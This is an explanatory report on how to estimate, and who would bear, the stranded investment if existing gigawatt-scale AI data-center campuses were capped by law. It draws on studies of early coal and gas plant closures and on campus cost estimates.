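# Stranded investment when existing gigawatt AI campuses are capped: how to estimate it and who would bear it

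## What a gigawatt AI campus is and what a cap on it would do

An AI campus is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings run as one site, that holds specialised AI chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. AI companies use these campuses to train models and run them for customers. The largest now have room for about a gigawatt (a billion watts) of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates a gigawatt with the average electricity demand of the city of Seattle and puts the cost of a campus that size above $30 billion. Developers commonly borrow much of that money against years of expected income.

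A facility cap is a legal limit on the size of one site, defined by its power, computing capacity, number of chips or permitted use. If a government set the limit below the size of an existing campus, the owner would have to switch part of it off or use it for less valuable work. The size of the resulting financial loss is not obvious, because the chips lose most of their value within a few years anyway, while the buildings can last for decades. It is also unclear who would bear the loss, because leases, guarantees and power contracts can shift it from the company that runs the machines to others. Governments and utilities have faced a similar problem when closing coal and gas plants early, and most of the available methods come from those cases.

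### What stands on the site and who has a stake in it

Most of the money goes into accelerators, the chips specialised for AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. They sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fast network links join the chips within a rack and the racks to each other, so thousands of chips can work on one job.

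Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water. Chillers outside the building then expel the heat, either by evaporating water in a cooling tower or by drawing air over refrigeration coils. Electricity comes through a substation from the grid, from gas turbines on the site, or from both. The plan for Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas, was to use on-site gas first and a larger grid connection later. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages, and the plans for one Amazon site that serves the AI company Anthropic list 238 of them.

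The electrical size of an AI campus is commonly given as either IT power or facility power. IT power is the capacity available to the computing equipment alone, while facility power adds cooling and other overheads, typically another 20 to 50 percent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, covers 99 of them, with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts and a facility power of 20.4 gigawatts, or 30 percent more. A law that capped a site at 1,000 megawatts of facility power would leave only about 670 to 830 megawatts for computing equipment. Average consumption runs at 60 to 80 percent of rated capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a cap on average draw would affect fewer sites than the same cap on rated capacity.

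The company that owns the chips is often not the one that uses them, and a third may own the buildings. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe builds the campus, Oracle owns the computing hardware and OpenAI uses it. In New Carlisle, Indiana, Anthropic uses a site owned by Amazon, one of the hyperscalers, the few companies that build and run computing sites at the largest scale. A campus also involves a utility, which may have built lines and power plants expecting many years of payments. Lenders are involved too, and the borrower may be a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own one project and borrow against it. Outsiders cannot always identify all these parties, and Epoch AI notes that it is often uncertain who uses the computers in a finished data center.

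### Sunk costs and stranded assets

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can recover. A stranded asset is one that loses value before the end of its expected life because rules, markets or technology change. Suppose a courier buys a diesel van for $40,000 and could resell it the next morning for $32,000. The $8,000 difference is sunk, even though the van will be useful for years. After three years, age and wear have reduced its value for city work to $20,000. The city then bans diesel vans from the centre, and the best offer for the van is $14,000, from a farmer. The ban has cost the courier $6,000, since the van had already lost $20,000 of its value before the ban.

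The money spent on a campus's foundations and trenches is sunk once they are built, but those assets are not stranded while the halls above them are in use. The full construction cost of a campus is therefore not the cost of capping it, because it includes spending on assets that may remain in use.

### Four ways to write a cap

A legislator could set the limit in any of four units, and each would stop something different at a site above it.

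| Limit set in | What would have to stop |
|---|---|
| Power | The operator switches off enough racks, with their share of the cooling, to bring the site under the limit in megawatts. |
| Computing capacity | The operator removes or disables chips until their combined speed falls under the limit. |
| Number of chips | The operator takes out the surplus chips, presumably the oldest and slowest. |
| Training alone | Training runs above a threshold stop, while every chip may go on running finished models or doing other permitted work. |

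Laws and treaties that count computing capacity need a common unit because chips differ in speed. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the speed of one Nvidia H100 accelerator. A US precedent for a capacity threshold is the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill that never became law, which defined a "covered data center" by the computing capacity of machines at one location.

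Which campuses a cap would bind depends on whether it limits power or computing capacity. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's campus in Memphis, at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It put New Carlisle at 1,037 megawatts and 818,000 H100-equivalents, and Abilene at 824 megawatts and just over a million. A cap of 1,000 megawatts of IT power would bind Colossus 2 and New Carlisle, while a cap of one million H100-equivalents would bind Colossus 2 and Abilene.

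What a cap limits also determines which equipment loses its use over time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months since August 2024. These rates imply that computing per watt at the record-holding sites doubles about every two years, though this is a rough inference from a handful of campuses. An owner under a fixed power cap could therefore regain lost computing capacity by installing newer chips in the halls that stay open. Under a fixed limit on computing capacity, each new round of chips would need less electricity, so more of the halls, chillers and grid connection would fall idle. A limit on chip count would encourage owners to buy the fastest chips on sale and would put no firm ceiling on either power or computing.

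In theory, a limit on training alone would reduce the equipment's value the least, because the owner could still use it to run finished models. The loss would then depend on how much customers would pay to run those models on chips and networks that the owner bought partly for training.

### What the existing proposals would do to a running campus

The most detailed text is the draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement limits the number of floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) used in training,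 but sets no maximum size for a site. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, with exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10²³ operations.

These ceilings are very low for a gigawatt campus. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the prohibited level. At that rate, a campus with a million H100-equivalents would reach it in about 17 minutes if the work were spread perfectly across the chips. Large campuses would in effect no longer train general-purpose models.

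Large data centers could stay open at their current sites under private ownership, doing non-AI work or running old models under inspection. The draft requires every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into such facilities, and the coalition's technical body could ask for further consolidation into fewer sites. Big monitored campuses could even gain tenants as a result.

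Other clauses would also hurt owners. If inspectors could not verify that chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to power them off. The technical body could also restrict the links between chips, or the chips' speed, to tell permitted use from training. Restricting speed would effectively limit capacity. The second-hand market would narrow because owners would need approval for every transfer of chips, with a presumption of refusal for buyers outside the agreement, and could not resell parts from decommissioned hardware without permission.

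Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting thresholds below what already exists. Its tonnage limits obliged the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of capital ships. They also suggest that the American government might centralise chips by taking private property and paying compensation, which would leave taxpayers with part of the cost. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for it did not yet exist.

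The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict AI systems, and its sponsors' summary includes no limit on power, chips or site size. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill in early September 2026 in a release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and unveiled it later that month. The one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set up rules and model reviews.

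How much of a campus would fall idle under this bill depends on how broadly its ban is interpreted. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the bill's text, which bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research, and Reason, which opposes the bill, concludes that it would outlaw what the leading laboratories already develop. On that reading, a campus serving such a model to customers would lose its main work as soon as the ban took effect, and its owner would have to find tenants with weaker models or other computing jobs. On a narrower reading, only the pause would affect the campus. Training of the most advanced systems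 would stop for a time, but customers could presumably keep using the models they have.

Neither outcome is likely soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since spoken of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, covering only AI that designs and builds better AI. It too would restrict one use of computers, not the size of a site.

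The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) comes nearest of the 2026 texts to regulating size. Sanders introduced it in the U.S. Senate in March, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It would bar the "construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, workers and local consent that expressly end the moratorium. The bill mentions 20 megawatts only in defining which sites it covers. In effect, it would cap every covered site at its size on the day of enactment, so no running campus would exceed the cap.

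The Senate bill's cost would fall on unfinished work, since construction could not "commence or proceed". Halls already running could continue to operate, but the bill does not define upgrading. If the term covers replacing old accelerators with new ones, a campus would keep its buildings and power while its chips fell further behind each year. Exporting hardware would do little to reduce the loss, because the bill also prohibits sending computing hardware to AI data centers in countries without comparable laws. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports naming all the financial vehicles involved in each site's operation, which would help trace who would bear a loss.

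None of these texts is law. As of December 2026, no law in force appears to cap the size of an operating AI campus. State and local rules change quickly, however, so pricing a particular site requires checking the rules that apply there. Both Sanders bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Existing law does constrain parts of a site. The US Clean Air Act, for example, imposes heavy permitting requirements above 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI estimates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that level in a few hours, which in practice confines diesel to backup.

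A moratorium on new construction differs from a cap. It reduces the value of land, permits and half-built halls, but it does not restrict machines already running and may raise their value by making computing scarcer. Nobody has yet enacted a cap that shrinks an operating campus, so an estimate of its cost has to assume the terms. The easiest term to overlook is the boundary of the site. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator. The Senate bill groups plots that are adjacent or otherwise connected and under common ownership, operation or control. Under wording like that, an owner might escape a cap by selling half the campus to an unrelated company that would run it separately, losing only the legal fees and any discount given to the buyer.

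## Choosing a measure of loss: what studies of coal and gas plants offer

Economists have spent more than a decade estimating what coal and gas plants would lose if climate policy closed them early. Their results range from a few hundred billion dollars to many trillions. Different climate targets explain some of that spread, and the choice of measure explains much of the rest. Anyone estimating the loss from capping an AI campus faces the same choice.

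### From unburnable reserves to stranded plants

Regulators used the term before climate economists did. When the United States and Britain opened their electricity markets to competition in the 1990s, some power plants lost value, and regulators called the losses "stranded costs". Caldecott's overview of research on stranded assets, *Introduction to Special Issue*, dates the climate version of the idea to 1989. That year, Krause and colleagues argued that tight limits on carbon emissions would make fossil-fuel infrastructure obsolete early and could lower the share prices of the companies that owned it. Hardly anyone took up the argument at the time.

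The idea that fossil-fuel reserves could become stranded reached investors in 2011 through *Unburnable Carbon*, a report from Carbon Tracker, a group that studies climate risk in financial markets. To have an 80 percent chance of staying within 2°C of warming, the world could emit no more than 886 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2000 and 2050. It had already emitted about 321 billion by 2011, which left 565 billion. Burning the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would emit 2,795 billion tonnes, so only about a fifth of them could be burned within that limit. Carbon Tracker applied that fraction to the reserves of the 200 largest listed fossil-fuel companies and concluded that up to 80 percent could become stranded.

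This count was in tonnes, so it did not directly measure financial loss. A field that nobody planned to drill until 2045 may contribute little to a share price today. The count also assumed that every company would have to leave the same fraction of its reserves in the ground, although cheap fields would probably outlast expensive ones. The number of megawatts above a facility cap similarly shows how much equipment has to stop, but the loss depends on what that equipment would have earned.

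A follow-up two years later, announced in *$674 billion annual spend on ‘unburnable’ fossil fuel assets* (2013) from CCCEP, a British research centre for climate economics, turned from reserves to investment. Companies can still withhold money they have not yet spent, so future spending belongs in a forecast of later stranding rather than in the loss from capping a campus that already runs.

Professions still define stranded assets differently. Accountants use the term impairment for writing down an asset whose recorded value exceeds what its owner can recover from it. The International Energy Agency (IEA) treats an investment as stranded if it stops earning an economic return before the end of the life its investors assumed. Caldecott and colleagues proposed a definition in 2013 that covers these uses: assets that have suffered "unanticipated or premature write-downs, devaluations, or conversion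 to liabilities".

Under the IEA's definition, a computing hall that still earned a modest return would not count as stranded, however much income it had lost to the cap. The broader definition includes the drop in value. The word "unanticipated" in that definition also helps to exclude the ordinary ageing of chips, which buyers expect. A building could also become a liability, worth less than nothing, if its owner has to restore the land or keep paying for power it cannot use.

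### Three measures and an example

The simplest measure is undepreciated book value, the purchase cost less the depreciation recorded so far. Accountants often spread the cost evenly over a fixed number of years. For an asset that cost C, is *a* years old and has an accounting life of D years:

Book value = C × (1 − a/D)

To estimate book value, one needs only the asset's price, purchase date and depreciation schedule, which companies often publish at least in outline. Book value is also the largest write-down the owner could take on the asset itself, but it ignores earnings. A plant with a book value of zero may still make money every year, while a new plant that barely covers its running costs keeps a high book value until the owner records an impairment.

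A second measure puts a price on the years of use that a closure takes away. If the owner expected the asset to run for E years in all:

Cost of lost life = C × (E − a)/E

This measure equals book value when the accounting life and the expected life match. They often differ, because accountants tend to choose a cautious figure while engineers look at how long similar machines have lasted. Some economists use a variant that treats the original investment like a mortgage. They convert the cost into equal annual charges that include a return on capital, then add up the discounted charges still outstanding when the plant closes.

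The third measure is the present value of lost profits. The estimator forecasts the asset's operating profit for each future year, once without the closure and once with it, and discounts the difference back to today at a rate r:

Lost profits = sum over each year t of (profit without closure − profit with closure) / (1 + r)ᵗ

The sum runs until the last year in which the asset would have earned anything. Operating profit means revenue less the running costs that would stop if the plant did. The purchase price is a sunk cost, so the formula leaves it out.

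Suppose a gas plant cost $1 billion. Its owner depreciates it over 20 years, and engineers expect it to run for 40. A law closes it at age 10, with no value left in the site. Without the law, the plant would have earned $40 million a year for another 15 years, after which cheaper competitors would have driven it out of the market. The discount rate is 6 percent.

| Measure | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
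| Book value | $1,000 million × (1 − 10/20) | $500 million |
| Cost of lost life | $1,000 million × (40 − 10)/40 | $750 million |
| Present value of lost profits | $40 million a year for 15 years at 6 percent | $388 million |

The mortgage variant gives about $915 million at the same interest rate, because early payments on a 40-year loan go mostly towards interest. If the plant had earned $100 million a year, its lost profits would be $971 million, making them the largest of the figures.

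Lost profits best measure what the closure costs the owner. In the first case, the owner would pay up to $388 million to keep the plant open, regardless of what the accounts recorded. But estimating lost profits requires a forecast of prices and costs, and forecasts made in good faith can differ by more than the gap between the other two measures.

### How the assumed life and age of a fleet change the answer

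Most studies of whole fleets avoid forecasting profits and work from cost and age. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, combined records of individual power plants with data on factories, vehicles and buildings. They estimated how much carbon dioxide the world's existing equipment would emit if it ran as it had in the past, and what that equipment was worth. For each class and age of equipment, they used a version of the book-value formula:

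Asset value = capacity × capital cost per unit × [(1 − 0.05) × share not yet depreciated + 0.05]

The 5 percent is a residual value that the equipment keeps however old it gets. Some kinds of equipment are assumed to lose the same amount of value each year. Others are assumed to depreciate geometrically, losing a constant percentage of their remaining value each year, so their largest losses come in the early years.

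The existing equipment would emit 658 billion tonnes if it ran as usual, more than the 420 to 580 billion then compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Its total value was about $22 trillion. Power plants and industry accounted for more than three quarters of the future emissions but only about $5 trillion of the value, so Tong and colleagues suggested retiring those first. Vehicles, ships and aircraft made up roughly two thirds of the value because they are numerous and expensive to replace. Like the vehicle fleet, an AI campus has most of its value in short-lived equipment.

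Age makes a large difference under this formula. In 2018 the average coal plant was 11.1 years old in China and 39.6 years old in the United States. With a 40-year life and equal yearly depreciation, a plant of the average Chinese age would retain about 74 percent of its cost, while a plant of the average American age would retain about 6 percent. *Shuttering fossil fuel power plants may cost less than expected* (2020), an account of Emily Grubert's model of individual American generators, reports that most of the country's fossil-fuel plants could complete a normal lifespan and still close by 2035.

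Tong and colleagues count no stranded capital in a coal plant older than 40 years, reasoning that its owner has already paid off the initial cost. This is sound when measuring lost book value but not lost profits, because a 45-year-old plant with cheap fuel and a good grid connection may still be worth a great deal to its owner.

The assumed life matters as much as the actual age. *Quantifying the regional stranded asset risks from new coal plants under 1.5°C*, by Edwards, Cui and colleagues, combines data on individual coal plants with a global model of energy and climate, and assumes that plants would otherwise run for 50 years. On that assumption, a 1.5°C limit would strand $880 billion if nobody built another coal plant, and $1.4 trillion if developers finished every plant in the pipeline. The study repeats the calculation for lives of 20 to 70 years, and the loss grows with the assumed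 life. Assuming that the world could generate less electricity from plant matter raises the $880 billion to $1.2 trillion, because coal plants would then have to close faster.

Edwards and colleagues also reviewed earlier estimates, two of which are unusually easy to compare. Both cover the world's fossil-fuel power plants, depreciate them in equal yearly steps and assume a 66 percent chance of staying below 2°C. In 2017, the IEA and the International Renewable Energy Agency estimated $320 billion. In 2019, Saygin and colleagues estimated $927 billion, using a 50-year life and different construction costs for richer and poorer countries. The scenarios probably differed in other ways too, so the gap can't be attributed with certainty to any one assumption. Still, the threefold difference is a good reason to distrust any total given without its assumed life and construction costs.

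Some studies measure stranding by lost use rather than lost money. Pfeiffer and colleagues (2018) compared the emissions that power plants would produce over a normal life with the amount that climate targets allow. According to Edwards and colleagues, the study treated a plant running at 80 percent of its normal rate as 20 percent stranded. By that measure, 51 to 58 percent of all operating, planned and unfinished capacity would be stranded. If developers cancelled everything they had planned, the figure for existing plants would be 10 to 20 percent.

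*Early retirement of power plants in climate mitigation scenarios* (Fofrich, Tong and colleagues, 2020) measures loss in years of plant operation. It compares the demand for coal and gas power in 171 scenarios, drawn from six models of the economy and climate, with what existing plants could supply, to work out how long the plants could keep running. Historically, coal plants ran for 39 years on average and gas plants for 36, with standard deviations of 14 and 13 years. In scenarios that met international climate targets, coal plants closed one to three decades earlier than they had in the past.

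Those lost years are hard to convert into dollars because construction costs and assumed plant lifetimes vary widely. Fofrich and colleagues cite construction costs of $200 to $5,000 per kilowatt, and the six models assumed coal plant lifetimes ranging from 30 to 60 years.

Owners can also comply by running a plant for fewer hours, or by mothballing it and restarting it later. The owner of a capped campus would have similar choices, and an idle hall would keep some value if the owner thought a later government might lift the cap. But a plant that runs too little may not be worth keeping open. Kefford and colleagues (2018), as reported in the review by Edwards and colleagues, used the mortgage variant and estimated a loss of $541 billion by 2060 across the United States, the European Union, China and India. The estimate rose to $773 billion when they assumed that plants would retire once their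 use fell below 40 percent of capacity. A half-empty computing hall would have the same problem, because much of its spending on staff, security and maintenance would continue.

The loss usually shrinks over time, but it may not while owners are still building. Two studies led by Caldecott, both in the same review, applied straight-line depreciation to every coal plant in a country. In China, the loss was 7.2 trillion yuan (about $1 trillion) if the plants were stranded by 2021, and it fell by about 1.4 trillion yuan for every five years that stranding was delayed. In Japan, the loss rose from 8.5 trillion yen if the plants were stranded in 2021 to 8.9 trillion yen if they were stranded in 2026. Plants built after 2016 would have accounted for 6.2 trillion yen of the 2026 loss.

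Plans are a poor guide to what owners will build, though. Two earlier studies using data from 2016 estimated that proposed coal plants would emit about 150 and 210 billion tonnes over their lives. Two years later, Tong and colleagues estimated about 100 billion, because developers had cancelled so many projects.

The more recent *Southeast Asia faces high stranded asset risk from coal power investments* (Fazeli, Do and colleagues, 2025) uses a Monte Carlo analysis to express the uncertainty as a range. The analysis repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs, in this case the growth of renewable power and the price of carbon. Coal plants now running or under construction in Southeast Asia could start to become stranded by 2042, with a total loss of $85 billion to $106 billion by 2060. Adding the planned plants raises the range to $100 billion to $123 billion. These ranges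 are narrow for a forecast 35 years ahead, and presumably reflect only the inputs the researchers chose to vary.

### Lost profits and the people who own them

In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues (2022) did the forecasting that most fleet studies avoid. They calculated the profits of 43,439 oil and gas production sites over 15 years under two scenarios. In the first, demand followed the IEA's 2019 projection of existing policies. In the second, the European Union and East Asian governments met their net-zero emissions targets. Profits were $1.4 trillion lower in the second scenario, with the difference discounted at 6 percent a year.

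In the first year the total loss was negative. Producers with low costs rushed to sell before demand fell, and earned windfall profits. A cap on large AI campuses could similarly benefit owners of smaller sites, who might be able to charge more once the largest had to cut back.

The estimated loss depends as much on what investors originally expected as on what they expect after the change. If they had already expected weak demand for oil, the same climate policies would have cost them less, so Semieniuk and colleagues also tested three other pairs of expectations. An estimate for a campus has the same weakness, because the campus's value without the cap rests on a guess about what customers would have paid for computing.

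They then traced the losses through the ownership records of 1.8 million companies. Sites in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accounted for 39 percent of the loss. Companies with headquarters in those countries bore 52 percent, and governments and individual investors there ultimately bore more than 55 percent. Governments worldwide bore $484 billion of the total. At 239 companies, losses exceeded shareholders' equity by a total of $129 billion, and that excess would put creditors' money at risk.

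Tracing owners in this way risks double counting. If a fund holds shares in an oil company and a bank holds shares in the fund, all three may record the same loss. Semieniuk and colleagues found that the losses of every financial institution along the chain added up to as much as $681 billion, compared with $438 billion for the financial companies and funds at the corporate-owner stage alone. An estimator who follows a campus through its landlord, tenant and lenders should total the loss at only one level.

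An earlier estimate by Mercure and colleagues (2018), who used an economic model from the same family, is more than eight times as large. Edwards and colleagues summarise it as $12 trillion under a 2°C target, or over 15 percent of the world's annual output. But it covers all sectors of the economy, and they class it as a measure of the remaining value of assets retired early, so comparing it with the $1.4 trillion for oil and gas profits is little help in judging which study is right.

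### What closing a plant cost its owner

Nearly all these figures are forecasts, but they can be compared with what Germany actually paid the owners of hard-coal plants to close. Germany set the payments by auction, in which each owner bid the sum it would accept per megawatt, up to a legal ceiling. In the first auction, in 2020, owners won roughly €317 million for closing about 4.8 gigawatts of capacity. The average was about €66,000 per megawatt, well below the ceiling of €165,000.

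One of the winners was Moorburg, a 1.6-gigawatt plant in Hamburg that the Swedish utility Vattenfall had opened five years earlier for about €3 billion. If that cost were depreciated evenly over 40 years, about €2.6 billion would have remained. Vattenfall chose to bid even though the ceiling limited its payment to €264 million, about a tenth of the remaining cost.

The bid reflected only part of the loss from Germany's coal policy, because Vattenfall was comparing a payment now with a few more years of operation. The law would have closed the plant eventually, perhaps without payment. Competition from renewable power and the rising price of carbon permits had also reduced what a coal plant could earn. Even so, the gap between €2.6 billion and €264 million is wide enough to make undepreciated cost a poor predictor of what an owner gives up by closing a plant. A new gigawatt campus would also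 have a high undepreciated cost, but its loss could be far smaller or larger than that cost, depending on the market for computing at the time.

Ahmed and colleagues (2017), whose study is included in the review by Edwards and colleagues, measured the cost of plants in the Philippines that stayed open but ran less than expected. They multiplied the payments due for each unit of capacity by the gap between the use assumed in the contracts and actual use. On the island of Mindanao, the cost came to about 3 billion pesos between 2014 and 2016. (Edwards and colleagues convert this to $60 billion, evidently a slip for $60 million.) The same method would suit a campus where a cap left some of the contracted capacity idle.

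### A formula for a capped campus

For a campus, the estimator can go through the assets one by one and compare what each would have been worth without the cap with the best thing the owner can still do with it:

Stranded value = sum over all assets of [value without the cap − the highest of (permitted use on site; use elsewhere, less the cost of moving; sale price, less the cost of removal)]

Each value is the present value of future operating profits, or a market price where one exists, and all should refer to the same date. If every option has a negative value, the owner will choose the least costly one, and the loss will exceed the asset's original value.

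Suppose a batch of chips would have been worth $100 million without the cap. Kept on the site for permitted work, they would be worth $60 million. At another site they would be worth $85 million, or $75 million after the $10 million cost of moving them. A buyer would pay $70 million, which leaves $65 million after the $5 million cost of removing them. The owner's best choice is to move them, so the loss on the chips is $25 million. The hall they leave behind was worth $40 million. Letting it for ordinary computing would be worth $22 million, more than a buyer would pay, so the loss on the hall is $18 million and the total loss is $43 million.

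An estimator can easily make two errors with this formula. The first is to credit the full income to both a hall and its chips, which earn it jointly, and so count the same loss twice. One remedy is to deduct a market rent for the hall from the chips' income and treat that rent as the hall's income. The second error is to choose conflicting options for different assets. For example, the same rack cannot be sold and also fill a hall that stays open. The owner would look for the best combination across the whole site, perhaps by moving the newest chips into the halls that stay open and selling the oldest.

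When no profit forecast is available, book value or the cost of lost life can stand in for the value without the cap. The estimator would still have to subtract the value of the best remaining use, which studies of power plants often set at zero or a small residual. Book value also indicates the write-down that shareholders and lenders would see in the accounts.

### What does not carry over from power plants

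The difference in lifespan has the largest effect. A one-year error in remaining life changes the estimated loss by 2.5 percent of the cost of a power plant on a 40-year schedule, but by 20 percent of the cost of chips on a five-year schedule. A single average life for the whole campus would overstate how long the chips last and understate how long the buildings do.

Owners can also move chips to another site. Tong and colleagues' residual value of 5 percent is plausible for a coal plant, whose owner can sell the land and scrap but can seldom relocate the boiler. Working accelerators may sell for far more than that if another site has spare power and cooling and the transfer is legal. Restrictions like those in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could leave many owners without a buyer. A cap that constrained many campuses at once would also lower the price of chips by putting many up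 for sale together.

The AI fleet is newer than any coal fleet in these studies, and companies are still adding to it quickly, so Japan, where the loss grew as the date moved back, is a closer comparison than the United States. Profits lost on halls that the owner hoped to build one day are not stranded investment, because nobody has yet invested in those halls. Estimators are tempted to include these profits when a fleet is growing, and losing them may disappoint shareholders.

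A law that closes a power plant stops all of it, while a cap stops only part of a campus. An owner who has to give up 40 percent of a site's power would presumably switch off the least profitable 40 percent, which would make the loss smaller than a proportional share. The loss could be larger than a proportional share if the campus earns a premium for running very large jobs across all its chips, because the halls that stay open would lose that premium too. Studies that add up losses at separate plants don't show how to measure this effect, so the estimator has to compare the whole site's income before and after the cap.

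### The owner's loss and society's loss

The formula measures what the owners lose, and society may lose more or less than that. Part of an owner's loss is often someone else's gain. If a forced sale makes chips $10 million cheaper, the buyer gains the $10 million that the seller loses. Compensation from taxpayers likewise shifts the owners' loss to taxpayers. When rival sites raise their prices because computing has become scarce, their owners gain at their customers' expense.

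Other losses don't appear in the owner's accounts. Semieniuk and colleagues found that the revenue lost in oil and gas was on average four times the lost profit, and most of the difference would have gone to workers and suppliers. Society's loss is smaller than the lost revenue, because many of those people would find other work and the materials would have other uses. The remaining loss is the income people miss while looking for work, plus any permanent fall in their earnings.

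Society's loss from capping a campus would mainly be the value of the computing no longer done, minus the value of the electricity, labour and equipment freed for other uses. The costs of moving chips and altering buildings would add to this loss. Customers often value a service at more than its price, so their loss could exceed the owner's lost profit even after subtracting the value of the freed resources.

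None of these measures include the benefits of the rule. Fofrich and colleagues note that the side benefits of closing polluting plants quickly often outweigh the financial burden. A government that capped AI campuses would also expect benefits, such as lower risk from advanced AI, and would have to weigh them against society's loss when deciding on the cap. An estimate of stranded value covers only the losses to owners and the people who financed them.

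## Counting what has been spent at the largest sites

The formula for stranded value applies to each asset separately, so an estimate starts with an inventory of the site's assets, including who owns each one, what it cost and when it began operating. Owners of gigawatt campuses do not usually publish an inventory, so outsiders measure the site's power, multiply it by a typical cost per gigawatt, and check the result against company disclosures. This gives a purchase cost, but does not yet account for the equipment's age or other uses.

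### Measuring a campus from outside

The machines that expel a campus's heat usually stand outdoors or on the roof, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts count the cooling units and fans, estimate how much heat units of that type and size can remove, and then apply two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

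Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power at full capacity. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence.

At one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the water flow in a permit. The method can also fail badly. The analysts first estimated a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another.

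When the number of chips is known, a more reliable method is to multiply it by the server power per chip and add 14 percent for the rest of the computing equipment. Where Epoch AI could check the cooling model against another reference, the model gave between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. That range overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same data. Overall, Epoch AI judges that an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

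### What a gigawatt costs

Published costs per gigawatt are further apart than they look, because some are per gigawatt of IT power and others are per gigawatt of facility power. Epoch AI uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works such as substations. The total is typically about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, because some of that power goes to cooling instead of servers.

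*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a one-gigawatt campus at $41 billion. The estimate scales up a campus with 200 megawatts of facility power and a PUE of 1.2, which leaves 166.7 megawatts for computing. At that size, the computing equipment costs $5.6 billion, the buildings and cooling $2.2 billion, and the extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion. Multiplying by five gives $28 billion, $11 billion and $2 billion per gigawatt of facility power.

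The highest figure comes from Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer of AI servers. Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports the Foxconn chairman's estimate for a site filled with Vera Rubin systems, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. The site would hold up to 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or $32 billion for the racks. The report does not specify whether a gigawatt means IT power or facility power, so the table below shows both, converted at a PUE of 1.2.

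| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt of IT power | Cost per gigawatt of facility power | Share spent on computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $38 billion | about $30 billion | 68 percent |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $49 billion | $41 billion | 68 percent |
| Foxconn, if it means IT power | $47 billion | $39 billion | at least 69 percent |
| Foxconn, if it means facility power | $56 billion | $47 billion | at least 69 percent |

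On a common basis, the gap between Epoch AI's and Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates grows from $3 billion to $11 billion. Computing equipment accounts for nearly $8 billion of that. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes Nvidia's GB300 racks, which draw 142 kilowatts and cost about $4 million each. The racks alone would then cost $28 billion per gigawatt of IT power, more than Epoch AI allows for all servers and networks. Epoch AI models the older GB200 racks, using public price estimates from SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm.

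Buildings and power account for the other $3.6 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh's allowance for power covers transmission line upgrades, substations and the grid connection. A utility may own some of that equipment, which would then belong in the utility's inventory rather than the campus owner's. Epoch AI assumes in its model that all electricity comes from the grid, so it leaves out any on-site power plant.

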